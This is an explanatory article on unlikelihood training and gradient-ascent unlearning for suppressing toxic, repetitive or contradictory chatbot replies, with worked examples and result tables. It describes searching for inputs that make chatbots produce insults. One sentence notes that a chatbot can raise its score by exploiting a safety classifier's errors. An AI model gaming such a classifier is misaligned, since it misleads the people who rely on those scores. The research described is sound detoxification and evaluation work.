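# Unlikelihood Training on Toxic Examples and Gradient-Ascent Unlearning

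## What does it mean to train a language model on examples of what it should not say?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text and writes by picking one piece after another according to those probabilities. Developers normally train it on text they want it to imitate. In unlikelihood training and gradient-ascent unlearning, they instead supply text the model should not produce, and each training step lowers the probability of that text. Dialogue researchers began doing this in 2019 to stop chatbots from giving malicious or contradictory replies, and later toxic ones. From about 2022, researchers in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of chosen data from a finished model, used a closely related step and found that it often ruined the model's ordinary writing as well.

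### From text to probabilities

The pieces are called tokens. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives typical vocabulary sizes of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. That is enough for most English words to be a single token, while rarer words break into several.

Take the unfinished sentence "You are so" and pretend that the vocabulary has only four tokens: "kind", "stupid", "late" and "tall". The network first computes a raw score for each, called a logit. Let the logits be 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and -0.5, numbers that Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* uses for a different sentence. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

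p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The resulting probabilities are 0.44 for "kind", 0.33 for "stupid", 0.15 for "late" and 0.08 for "tall". Probabilities add up to one, so one token's probability can rise only if another's falls. The model writes by drawing a token at random according to these probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating the process. It would choose "stupid" about one time in three. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

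Now suppose the training text reads "You are so kind". The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is -log p("kind"), or 0.81 with natural logarithms. It would be zero if the model had given "kind" a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. For a longer text, the loss is the average across all tokens. The log-likelihood is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, so reducing the loss increases the log-likelihood, which is why this is called likelihood training.

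The method for reducing the loss is gradient descent. It works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter of the network, then moves every parameter a little way in the direction that helps. A setting called the learning rate fixes the size of the move; if it is too high, as *Logistic Regression*, another chapter of the textbook, explains, the steps overshoot the minimum. For the logits the direction is very simple. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, give it as 1 - p for the correct token and -p for every other token. A real step changes the network's weights and moves the logits only through them, but applying the push directly to the logits, with a learning rate of 1, shows what happens:

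| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Push | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 1.20 | 0.44 | +0.56 | 1.76 | 0.64 |
| stupid | 0.90 | 0.33 | -0.33 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| late | 0.10 | 0.15 | -0.15 | -0.05 | 0.11 |
| tall | -0.50 | 0.08 | -0.08 | -0.58 | 0.06 |

The loss falls from 0.81 to 0.45. "Stupid" and "late" both become less probable, but only because neither is "kind". The size of each push depends on how probable the token was, regardless of whether it is an insult.

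Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the inverse of the probability the model gives the text, corrected for length: P(text) to the power -1/n for a text of n tokens. For the single token "kind" it is 1/0.44, or about 2.3, before the step and 1.6 after it. A model that spread its probability evenly over the four tokens would score 4. Researchers compute perplexity on ordinary text kept out of training, and a sharp rise after an intervention is a sign that the model no longer writes fluently. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing perplexities between models that split text into tokens differently, but this problem doesn't arise when comparing one model before and after fine-tuning. Models with low perplexity can still give bad replies. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) observe in *Director* that such models still produce toxic, repetitive and contradictory text.

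### Scoring a reply for toxicity

A toxicity classifier is a separate model that scores a text from 0 to 1. Much of the research has relied on Perspective API, a service from the Google unit Jigsaw. Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw trained the classifier on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. The score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, and researchers usually call a text toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher.

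Because generation is random, a single reply is weak evidence of how a model behaves. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, therefore collected about 100,000 sentence openings from the web and had each model continue every one 25 times, for up to 20 tokens. They reported two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among the 25 continuations, averaged over the prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores at least 0.5. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the toxicity probability was 0.88 on toxic prompts and 0.48 on non-toxic ones.

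That second figure is the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, so it can be much higher than the share of GPT-2's continuations that were toxic. A model that independently produced a toxic continuation 2.6 percent of the time on every prompt would reach 0.48. Dialogue studies often report a simpler measure. Arora and colleagues had chatbots answer toxic comments from Wikipedia and counted the replies that a safety classifier accepted, about 61 percent for their unmodified chatbot. They trained that classifier independently of the models under test, which is sensible because a chatbot can otherwise improve its score by exploiting the errors of the classifier that guided it.

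Perspective does make errors. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 GPT-2 outputs themselves, they agreed with it in 80 percent of pairwise comparisons, compared with 88 percent for human-written text. They also cite evidence that such classifiers overrate the toxicity of text in African American English and of sentences that merely mention a minority identity ("I'm a gay man"). *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) also took its automatic measures from *RealToxicityPrompts*, but used human ratings as its primary target. The older measurements will soon be harder to rerun, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service.

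### Why ordinary training produces toxic replies

If the training text had read "You are so stupid", the same gradient step would have raised the probability of "stupid" from 0.33 to 0.57. Likelihood training makes whatever the text contains more probable, and web text contains a fair amount of abuse. Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3 percent of the documents in GPT-2's training data scored as toxic, even though OpenAI had used a blocklist to keep offensive sources out.

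They also tested the link directly by training GPT-2 further on documents from an open copy of that data. Without any prompt, the original model had a toxicity probability of 0.33. Extra training on toxic documents raised it to 0.93, and extra training on non-toxic documents lowered it to 0.09. Because the model and procedure were the same and only the text differed, this is good evidence that toxicity comes from imitation, at least as measured by Perspective.

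The prompt also matters. Arora and colleagues observed that their unmodified chatbot tended to answer toxic comments with toxic replies, as if continuing a conversation between two toxic people. This is correct behaviour for next-token prediction, because insults often follow insults in the training data.

### What curated text leaves out

The obvious remedy is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, here with the toxic documents removed. The non-toxic training run above did this and was among the most effective methods that Gehman and colleagues tried, but it fell well short of eliminating toxicity. The toxicity probability dropped from 0.88 to 0.59 on toxic prompts and from 0.48 to 0.23 on non-toxic prompts.

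The table of the gradient step suggests why. Clean text contains only positive examples, meaning text the model should produce. Training on "You are so kind" lowers "stupid" only as a by-product, under the same rule that lowers the harmless "late". No term in the loss marks a particular reply as wrong. The by-product also arises mainly in contexts like those in the clean text, so if that text contains few exchanges that open with an insult, training on it does little to change how the model answers an insult.

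Arora and colleagues point out that a developer may have a large dataset of replies that people have labelled as toxic or contradictory, but the standard objective, likelihood training, offers no way to use them. Gehman and colleagues had already suggested using handpicked toxic documents as "negative examples" to steer generation, and had asked whether a model can ever fully forget the toxic text in its pretraining data.

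### Negative examples

A negative example is a text, or a reply to a given prompt, that developers train the model not to produce. In the toy case, it is "stupid" as a continuation of "You are so", labeled as unwanted. Training then lowers the probability the model assigns to that continuation.

There are two main ways to make a model less likely to produce unwanted text. The unlikelihood loss, which Welleck and colleagues proposed in 2019 to reduce repetition, adds a penalty of -log(1 - p) for an unwanted token with probability p. This penalty shrinks to zero as p does. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary training step, so it lowers log p on the unwanted text instead of raising it, and log p has no lower limit.

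Neither method specifies which tokens should gain the probability that the unwanted ones lose. If "stupid" drops from 0.33 to nearly nothing, about a third of the total has to move to other tokens, and the label doesn't indicate which. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) accept this in *Large Language Model Unlearning*. They have no examples of good answers to harmful prompts, so they count an unrelated or even nonsensical string as a success, arguing that one harmful answer does more damage than many polite ones can repair. Others are less willing to accept such answers, and the usual safeguard is to add a positive term, a second part of the training objective that maintains performance on wanted text. Yao and colleagues also train on normal prompts and answers to protect the model's behaviour elsewhere.

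Negative examples are attractive partly because they are cheap. Users report bad replies for free, and testers who deliberately provoke a model can collect more, whereas developers often have to pay people to write good replies. Using negative information in training is also no longer unusual. Jurafsky and Martin describe the last stage of training a present-day assistant, in which the developer supplies pairs of continuations, one accepted and one rejected, and trains the model to produce the accepted one rather than the rejected one. This differs from training on negative examples alone because every rejected reply is paired with a better one.

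### Suppressing an output and unlearning data

Someone who trains a language model to assign lower probability to toxic text may want it either to stop producing such text or to resemble a model that never learned from it.

The first aim, suppression, concerns behaviour, so testing the model's outputs is enough to judge it. Judging unlearning in the strict sense requires a comparison with another model. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines unlearning using a training set D, a forget set F, which is the part of D whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is the rest of D. Unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is indistinguishable, exactly or approximately, from one trained from scratch on the retain set. Retraining a large model is usually far too expensive, so developers try to reach the same result by adjusting the existing one.

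Suppression and unlearning can have different target probabilities. Suppose F is a collection of abusive forum posts, and a model retrained without them would still give "stupid" a probability of 0.10 after "You are so", because the phrase also appears in the novels and film scripts it was trained on. Suppression then aims for zero and unlearning for 0.10, so a method that reaches zero has overshot the unlearning target. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a retrained model may still predict some of the forgotten examples correctly, because it generalises from the remaining data.

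Removing data doesn't guarantee clean outputs either. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training set, and the model might still draw something that looks like him. Similarly, according to Jurafsky and Martin, models trained on toxicity-filtered text are only somewhat less toxic, and they are worse at recognising toxicity. The retrained model that serves as the standard for unlearning may therefore still produce toxic text at times, and may be worse at recognising toxicity than a model that was only trained to suppress it.

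It is also unclear what the forget set should be for toxicity. Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for undoing the training on specific examples, and would reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour that those examples represent. Removing toxic language is one of their examples of unlearning. The right comparison is then a model that never saw any toxic text, but in practice nobody can list every toxic passage in a web-scale corpus.

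*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) treats weakening the data's traces in a model's internal representations as a middle ground between suppressing the model's output and true forgetting, which it calls an open challenge for large language models. Yoon and colleagues class both unlikelihood training and gradient ascent as suppression of output likelihood, which in general doesn't guarantee a match with a retrained model. Yao and colleagues use "unlearning" in their title, but their stated goal is to move the answers to harmful prompts as far as possible from the unwanted ones, not to match a retrained model.

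## How did the first negative training on malicious replies work, and what did it damage?

In March 2019, about three years before gradient ascent became a common way to make language models forget, two MIT researchers used it to stop a chatbot from insulting people. In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) took a trained chatbot, found malicious replies to which it gave high probability, and trained it further to make those replies less probable. They called this negative training and, to their knowledge, were the first to try it on a dialogue model. They presented the final version of the paper, He and Glass (2020), at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2020.

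He and Glass had found the problem in their own earlier work, *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models* (2018). They wrote lists of malicious sentences and searched for inputs that would make a normally trained chatbot likely to produce them. They found such inputs for about a tenth of the sentences, even when the training data was polite technical support or recorded telephone conversations.

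### Deriving the update

He and Glass start from the quantity a developer would want to reduce, the expected rate of bad replies. Let c(x, y) be 1 if y is a bad reply to the input x, and 0 otherwise. For a model with parameters θ, the rate is

R(θ) = average over test inputs x of [ sum over all replies y of P(y | x) × c(x, y) ]

Nobody can add up all possible replies, so the gradient has to take a form that a developer can estimate from samples. The derivative of log P is the derivative of P divided by P, which means that ∇P = P × ∇log P. Putting this into the sum gives

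∇R(θ) = average over test inputs x and the model's own replies y of [ c(x, y) × ∇log P(y | x) ]

This is the log-derivative trick, a standard tool of reinforcement learning (training a model by scoring what it does). Acceptable replies drop out because c is zero for them. Each bad reply contributes the gradient of its log-probability, and to reduce R the developer moves the parameters against that gradient, with a learning rate α:

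θ ← θ − α × ∇log P(bad reply | x)

Likelihood training minimises −log P, so its update on a good reply is θ ← θ + α × ∇log P(good reply | x). He and Glass's update differs only in sign, so it is gradient ascent on the usual loss, although they derived it as a way to minimise risk and didn't call it gradient ascent. He (2022) points out the reversed sign in the slides of his thesis defence, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Neural Language Generation*. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) cites the method as an example of gradient ascent and lists it among work on unlearning.

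If "stupid" is the unwanted word after "You are so" in the previous section's toy model, one such step with a learning rate of 1 on the logits cuts its probability from 0.33 to 0.15. Nearly all of the lost probability goes to "kind", which rises from 0.44 to 0.62, because the step raises each other word's logit in proportion to that word's current probability.

In preliminary experiments, He and Glass found that the model needed a positive term alongside the negative update to keep its original performance. The full objective is R plus λ times the ordinary loss on the training data, with λ set to 0.1 or 1 depending on the dataset.

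### The training loop

The procedure for malicious replies begins with a list of 500 handwritten target sentences, such as "you are stupid" and "you are broken". For each target, a search program looks for an input that makes the chatbot as likely as possible to give that reply. For the target "no one will help you", one input it found for the technical-support chatbot was a harmless request to wait a minute.

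The program then checks whether the target counts as a hit, which in the experiments below means that the chatbot gives every word of the target, including the marker that ends the sentence, a log-probability above a fixed threshold. He and Glass set the threshold at the average log-probability per word that the chatbot gave to real replies in the test data. They reasoned that a model should not give an insult a higher probability than what people actually said.

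As long as the target is a hit, the loop makes one negative update on the target and one positive update on an exchange from the ordinary training data. It moves to the next target once the current one is no longer a hit, which usually takes several updates. He and Glass went through the list 20 times and searched for new inputs on each pass, because a chatbot that no longer gives the insult after one input may still give it after another.

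The loop departs from the derivation in how it weights bad replies. In the formula for ∇R, a bad reply counts in proportion to how often the model produces it, so its influence fades as it becomes rare. The loop instead takes its targets from a fixed list and gives each update full weight, however improbable the target already is. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that lowering log-probability on a fixed set of bad examples is an unbounded objective, whereas sampling from the model itself avoids the problem because improbable replies seldom turn up. He and Glass largely avoided this problem because their hit test ends the updates on a target as soon as any one of its words falls below a threshold probability, which was about 1 in 59 for the technical-support chatbot.

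In 2025, Zhao and colleagues kept the same three parts but replaced the handwritten list. They trained a second model to propose low-scoring replies that the main model was still fairly likely to produce, and applied gradient ascent to those replies. The positive term was reinforcement learning to raise the average score. In a small test, they had a model continue "This man is a" with up to two tokens and calculated the total probability of continuations containing words from a list made up mostly of swear words. Their method reduced this probability far below its level under standard reinforcement learning, with almost the same average score. Their more realistic experiments, on models of up to about a billion parameters, also gave a better trade-off between average quality and bad outputs.

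### Hit rates and perplexity

He and Glass tested three chatbots. The Ubuntu chatbot learned from 200,000 online technical-support dialogues, the Switchboard chatbot from 1,100 telephone conversations, and the OpenSubtitles chatbot from the subtitles of 5,000 films, which contain many insults and threats. Each was a small recurrent network, a single-layer LSTM with 600 units, that took only the previous sentence of the conversation as input.

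They also wrote a second list of 500 targets, which they kept out of training, to test whether the effect carried over to other malicious sentences. In some runs they added 500 or 2,000 paraphrases, generated by another neural network, to the training list. The Switchboard figures below come from He's slides.

| Chatbot | Negative examples | Targets tested | Hits before | Hits after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
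|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 500 targets | Held-out list | 12.6% | 2% | 59.49 | 60.42 |
| Ubuntu | Targets and paraphrases | Held-out list | 12.6% | 0% | 59.49 | 62.11 |
| Switchboard | Not specified | Training list | 27.8% | 1.3% | 42.81 | 43.51 |
| Switchboard | Not specified | Held-out list | 27.6% | 2.6% | 42.81 | 43.51 |
| OpenSubtitles | 500 targets | Training list | 40.7% | 5.8% | 70.81 | 77.90 |

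Negative training did little damage on Ubuntu. Perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose by 1.6 percent without paraphrases and by 4.4 percent with them, far short of the collapse that unlearning researchers later saw. The results on Switchboard look similar.

Results on OpenSubtitles were worse on both measures. Perplexity rose by 10 percent, and 5.8 percent of the training targets were still hits, although He and Glass write in their text that the rate fell below 5 percent. A likely reason is that the positive updates use the same film dialogue, so some of them train the chatbot on insults while the negative updates make such replies less likely.

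A hit also required much less than an actual insult in conversation. On Ubuntu, a three-word target with its end marker could pass the test with a total probability of about one in 12 million, even after an input that a program had searched for. When the chatbots always chose the most probable next word, they produced very few of the malicious targets even before negative training. The drop from 12.6 percent to 0 means that the search stopped finding inputs that worked. It doesn't measure how often users would have been insulted before or after the training. A longer search finds slightly more hits, according to He and Glass.

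The held-out list is a fairly easy test of generalisation. It includes "you are so stupid" and "are you broken", while the training list includes "you are stupid" and "you are broken". The targets were also short. In the 2018 paper, which used a very similar list, nearly all had at most seven words. The experiment couldn't detect whether the chatbots had become less hostile in sentences unlike those on the lists, because nobody scored their free replies for toxicity.

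He and Glass checked for damage to ordinary conversation mainly by measuring perplexity and reading samples. They found that the replies on Switchboard had changed little. But the chatbots were weak to begin with, so a moderate loss of quality would be hard to see. For example, in reply to a remark about someone who had worked for the United Fruit Company, the original model said "it was kind of a frightening senators", and the retrained one said "it was good housekeeping".

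### Common words penalised everywhere

Perplexity did show one kind of damage. A negative update on "you are stupid" lowers the probability of "you" and "are" as well as "stupid". Four of the five training targets that He and Glass print begin with "you". He and Glass found that the training severely penalised words that were frequent in the target list, and that the model sometimes gave these words low probability even in ordinary test dialogue, especially when λ was small.

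This can happen because the network uses the same weights to score a word in every sentence. Hundreds of updates meant to lower the score of "you" in hostile replies can do so by lowering it in general, and only the positive term pushes it back up.

Their remedy, frequent word avoiding, was to apply no negative gradient to the seven most frequent tokens in the target list. For the target "i hate you", they penalised only "hate", and not "i", "you" or the end marker. Unlearning researchers later developed other ways to choose which tokens to penalise.

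The remedy helped but was crude. He and Glass compared word probabilities in the OpenSubtitles chatbot before and after negative training. Almost every word of the malicious sentences had become less probable, and the drop was largest without the remedy. They would have liked to penalise only "take my revenge" in "i shall take my revenge", and they left open whether negative training could truly teach "manners". Word frequency is a poor guide to which words make a sentence malicious. No single word in "no one will help you" is offensive, and a support chatbot that learned to avoid "help" would be less useful.

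### Replies that would not end

He and Glass used the same update on a second fault, the chatbot's habit of answering almost everything with "i don't know". During training, they counted its recent replies and treated any reply that made up more than a set share of them as a negative example. These negative examples came from the model itself, as in the derivation, and they stopped penalising a reply once it was no longer frequent.

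The first results were long and ungrammatical. One reply began "i don't know if it's a real valid deterrent crime crime yeah". He and Glass attributed this to the end-of-sentence token, which occurs in every negative example and so was penalised every time. The sample fits that explanation well, because the chatbot still opens with the words it was meant to avoid, but continues past the point where the penalised reply ends.

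Removing the negative gradient from the end token made replies extremely short, but multiplying it by 0.1 worked. The most frequent reply then fell from 37.4 to 9.8 percent of all replies on Switchboard and from 20 to 0.6 percent on OpenSubtitles, compared with 10 and 0.47 percent among the real human replies. Perplexity rose from 42.81 to 44.32 on Switchboard and from 70.81 to 75.71 on OpenSubtitles. Setting the permitted share for any one reply too low again made replies too long or ungrammatical, and even good settings sometimes produced varied replies unrelated to the input.

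To check the quality of single replies, He and Glass had four English speakers compare the chatbot's replies before and after this training, using 300 samples per dataset. On Switchboard, the raters preferred the retrained chatbot in 36.4 percent of comparisons and the original in 18.3 percent. The gap was smaller on Ubuntu (21.3 to 14 percent) and smaller still on OpenSubtitles (22.6 to 19 percent). Between 45 and 65 percent of the comparisons on each dataset were ties.

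He and Glass describe this as a win by a significant margin on all three datasets. That is true for Switchboard, but on OpenSubtitles the margin was about 68 preferences to 57, which could easily be chance. The result is evidence against a large loss of quality, but only in the frequent-reply experiment, because the raters did not judge the chatbots trained against malicious targets.

An independent test three years later was much less favourable. *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2022) used the frequent-reply version of negative training as a baseline for its own method, applying it to a transformer, the type of network behind present-day language models. On DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, BLEU-4, which measures how far the replies share word sequences with human ones, fell from 0.395 to 0.183, whereas He and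 Glass had seen the score hold steady or improve. Three annotators compared 50 replies for fluency and preferred the new method in 91.3 percent of judgements and negative training in 0.7 percent.

He and Glass had described the same fault. Asked about a refund for a skirt, the chatbot answered "That's fine. Your mind and address number. number. And date are available." Li and colleagues suggest that a stock phrase with a meaningless tail escapes the penalty because the reply as a whole is no longer frequent. They set the permitted share (1 percent) and the positive weight (1) as He and Glass recommended but don't mention reducing the gradient on the end token, so the test may have run without that fix. Part of the damage depended on how the chatbot picked its words. When Li and colleagues used a search over several candidate replies with a penalty on length, the negatively trained model had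 a BLEU-4 score of 0.334, against 0.372 for the model without negative training.

Li and colleagues ran the same comparison on a chatbot trained with the unlikelihood loss against overused words. It also rambled, losing on fluency by 92.7 percent to 0, so gradient ascent can't be the only cause of the rambling. The unlikelihood method had entered dialogue research in November 2019 with *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, which cites negative training as closer to its own approach than other work on improving chatbots. Tianxing He lists the unlikelihood papers in his slides as independent work.

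## How does the unlikelihood loss work, and how was it extended to whole replies?

The unlikelihood loss began as a way to reduce repetition in generated text. In August 2019, Welleck and colleagues at New York University and Facebook AI Research trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. One continuation was little more than "We're going to crash" repeated over and over. Across the model's continuations, about 44 percent of four-word sequences repeated an earlier one, compared with 0.5 percent in human text.

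"Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training" attributes repetitive text to likelihood training. A model can reach a low loss by giving the right word a fair share of the probability without ever ranking it first, but greedy decoding uses only the top-ranked word. The model also sees only human-written context during training, so it never learns to recover once its own text starts to loop. As evidence, the paper reports that when the model was given human text, its top prediction for the next word had already appeared in the previous 128 words 63 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the actual next word.

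This evidence is weaker than it looks because greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, caused much of the repetition. That word is often a common one like "the", so even a model with perfect probabilities would repeat words more than people do under greedy decoding. When the same model drew at random from its 50 most probable words, only about 1.7 percent of the four-word sequences were repeats. A model that writes well under either method is still worth having.

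### The loss and its weight

The unlikelihood loss needs a list of negative candidates, the tokens that the model should not produce at a given position:

unlikelihood loss = -(sum of log(1 - p(c)) over every negative candidate c)

For a single candidate, it takes these values, shown beside log p, the quantity that gradient ascent pushes down:

| Probability of the unwanted token | Unlikelihood loss | log p |
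|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 | -0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | -0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | -4.61 |

Cutting the token's probability p from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the loss by 1.61, and cutting it from 0.5 to 0.01 lowers the loss by another 0.68. Any further cut can lower the loss by at most 0.01. By contrast, log p falls by 4.61 as p drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, and by the same amount for every further factor of 100.

Welleck and colleagues always combine the penalty with a positive term, which is ordinary likelihood training. In the simplest version, both act at every position of the training text:

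loss at one position = -log p(correct token) + α × unlikelihood loss

The weight α sets how much the penalty counts. At zero, the objective is plain likelihood training.

### Penalising tokens and penalising generated text

The simplest version is the token-level objective. Its negative candidates are all the tokens that have already occurred in the passage, except the correct next one. For example, at the fourth position in the training text "the dog chased the cat", the candidates are "dog" and "chased". "The" has also occurred, but it is excluded because it is the correct token. At the fifth position, the correct token is "cat", so the candidates are "the", "dog" and "chased".

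Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.3 at this fifth position, "dog" 0.4, "the" 0.05 and "chased" 0.01. The likelihood part of the loss is 1.20. With α at 1, the penalties are 0.51 for "dog", 0.05 for "the" and 0.01 for "chased". Nearly all of the penalty falls on "dog", the only repeat the model was likely to make.

The list needs no human labels, but it is indiscriminate. The training passages were 1,536 words long, so common words such as "of" were candidates at almost every position where they weren't the correct next word. Welleck and colleagues wanted this side effect because their model also overused common words.

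The token-level objective trains only on passages that people wrote. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a sequence-level objective that penalises repetition in the model's own text. They give the model the first 50 words of a training passage and let it write 100 more by greedy decoding. They then apply the unlikelihood loss to each word that belongs to a repeated sequence. If the model writes "We're going to crash" twice, only the second copy counts as a negative example.

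They used this objective only for fine-tuning, over 1,500 updates. About half the updates applied the sequence-level penalty, and the rest used the loss from the model's original training, which supplied the positive term. As with He and Glass's overused replies, these negative examples become scarce once the model rarely shows the fault.

### Results on Wikipedia text

The published version, *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020), appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The figures below are test results for the same study from Kulikov's doctoral thesis, *Characterizing and Resolving Degeneracies in Neural Autoregressive Text Generation* (2022). The collection of articles, Wikitext-103, contains over 100 million words.

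| Training | Repeated four-word sequences, greedy decoding | Distinct words in continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | .442 | 10,800 | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | .283 | 13,200 | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | .137 | 13,100 | 25.42 |
| Both | .058 | 15,400 | 26.72 |
| Human text | .006 | 19,800 | – |

Using both objectives cut repetition by 87 percent, and perplexity rose by about 4 percent. The 2019 preprint has almost the same result, with repetition falling from .453 to .059 and perplexity rising from 25.70 to 26.84.

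The entire increase in perplexity came from the token-level objective. A model that received only the sequence-level fine-tuning had slightly lower perplexity than the original and repeated itself less than a third as much. This makes sense because the sequence-level penalty applies only to words the model has misused.

Crowdworkers also compared pairs of continuations and chose the more natural one. They preferred the model trained with both objectives to the likelihood model in 41 of 50 comparisons. With the token-level objective alone, the margin over the likelihood model was 17 to 13, which could easily be chance. They still preferred human text to the combined model's by 46 to 26.

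The 82 percent probably overstates the improvement. To screen out careless raters, the researchers asked two test questions that compared real text with a greedy continuation from the likelihood model, and they excluded the 61 percent of raters who failed at least one. The remaining raters had therefore already shown that they disliked the kind of text this model wrote. The comparison with nucleus sampling, which draws words at random from the most probable ones, is less open to this objection. Crowdworkers preferred the unlikelihood model by only 47 to 33, which isn't statistically significant, although a small group of language researchers preferred it by 30 to 6.

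How much unlikelihood training raises perplexity depends on the model and the set-up. Kulikov reports that sequence-level fine-tuning reduced GPT-2's repetition from .506 to .042, and says language-modelling quality was maintained because perplexity fell from 20.75 to 18.49. But fine-tuning GPT-2 on the same articles with likelihood alone lowered perplexity to 15.82. The unlikelihood model's perplexity was 17 percent higher than this fairer baseline, perhaps partly because the model had less ordinary training.

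Perplexity did not rise in an independent test. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, also fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikitext-103 and measured a perplexity of 13.27 with unlikelihood updates and 13.83 without them. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022), which proposes a different loss against repetition, reports much less repetition and a slight rise in perplexity.

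### Random penalties

Welleck and colleagues also tried the sequence-level objective with candidates chosen at random from the model's continuations. Penalising 10 percent of the words this way cut repetition under greedy decoding from .429 to .253 on their validation data. The greedy text was so repetitive that even random penalties often fell on repeated words.

By contrast, penalising a random 90 percent left repetition under greedy decoding no better than before, at .434, and halved the number of distinct words in the continuations from 10,600 to 5,300. Perplexity rose from 24.59 to 26.52. Results with beam search, which tracks several candidate texts at once, did improve, but Welleck and colleagues did not explain the difference.

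This matters for negative examples that are whole replies, because the penalty also falls on nearly every word in them. In the random experiment, the penalties carried almost no information about which words were wrong. When a reply is labelled bad, the label at least marks the reply as a whole as wrong, but the loss still penalizes its harmless words like the rest.

### A general form for dialogue

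In November 2019 an overlapping team, led by Margaret Li, applied the loss to chatbots in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, which they presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics meeting in 2020. They wrote the loss in a more general form. For a context x and a reply y, it is

unlikelihood loss = -(sum over positions t and candidates c of β(c) × log(1 - p(c | x, y before t)))

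and the full objective is the likelihood loss plus α times this. The new element is β, a scale that lets some tokens count more than others. Welleck and colleagues had in effect set it to 1 throughout. A developer can now choose the contexts, the replies, the candidates and the scale to suit the fault in question.

Margaret Li and colleagues began with a transformer trained on about 2.2 billion examples of Reddit comments and fine-tuned it for each task. On ELI5, a set of questions that call for long answers, the model trained with the standard likelihood loss scored .617 for repetition. Penalising repeats reduced the score to .055 and raised perplexity only from 21.0 to 21.4.

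Penalising one fault could make another worse. In Wizard of Wikipedia, where the chatbot bases its replies on encyclopedia passages, 44 percent of the word sequences in its replies were copied from the context, compared with 16 percent for people. A penalty on copying alone reduced this to 23 percent, but repetition within replies rose from 1.4 to 3.7 percent. The penalty likely shifted some probability from copied words to repeated ones.

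### What a very large α does

The scale β does its main work in an experiment on vocabulary. The chatbot used common words too often, so Margaret Li and colleagues penalised each word in its replies in proportion to how much the model overused it:

β(c) = p_model(c) × log(p_model(c) / p_human(c))

Here p_model is the word's share of the model's recent output, and p_human is its share of human text. If a word makes up 5 percent of the model's output and 4 percent of human text, β is 0.05 × log(1.25), or about 0.011. Words the model doesn't overuse get no penalty.

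They fine-tuned the chatbot with values of α from 1 to 1,000. "Common words" here means the most frequent words that together make up 40 percent of human usage. F1 measures how much the replies overlap with the human ones, and higher is better.

| α | Common words as a share of output | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | .491 | 11.4 | .199 |
| 1 | .483 | 11.4 | .200 |
| 10 | .459 | 11.9 | .201 |
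| 100 | .430 | 12.5 | .190 |
| 1,000 | .399 | 14.4 | .174 |

At 1,000, the chatbot used common words at almost exactly the human rate of .400. The share of the rarest words rose only from .068 to .073, still below the human share of .100. Most of the drop in common words was taken up by medium-frequency words, which the retrained chatbot used more than people do.

A weight of 1,000 is less extreme than it sounds because it multiplies a very small β, and in the example above the product is about 11. That weight still raised perplexity by 26 percent, which Margaret Li and colleagues describe as small. The rise is larger, in relative terms, than any He and Glass saw on their chatbots with gradient ascent. A high enough weight on the unlikelihood loss can therefore make the model worse at predicting ordinary text, although here the damage grew gradually and the model didn't collapse. Human raters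 significantly preferred the penalised chatbot to the original at both weights they judged.

### Every token of a bad reply

In the experiments on repetition and vocabulary, a program could find the negative candidates by counting words, but counting words won't find a contradiction. If a chatbot says "I do not like running" and then "I love running", the second sentence contradicts the first even though each of its words is fine by itself.

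The solution was to use replies that people had already labelled as bad. Given a context x and a bad reply, Margaret Li and colleagues make each token of the reply the negative candidate at its own position. With β at 1, the loss is

unlikelihood loss on a bad reply = -(sum over positions t of log(1 - p(token t of the bad reply | x, the tokens before it)))

This turns a penalty on single words into a penalty on a whole reply. It requires only a label for the reply, not a judgement about which word is at fault.

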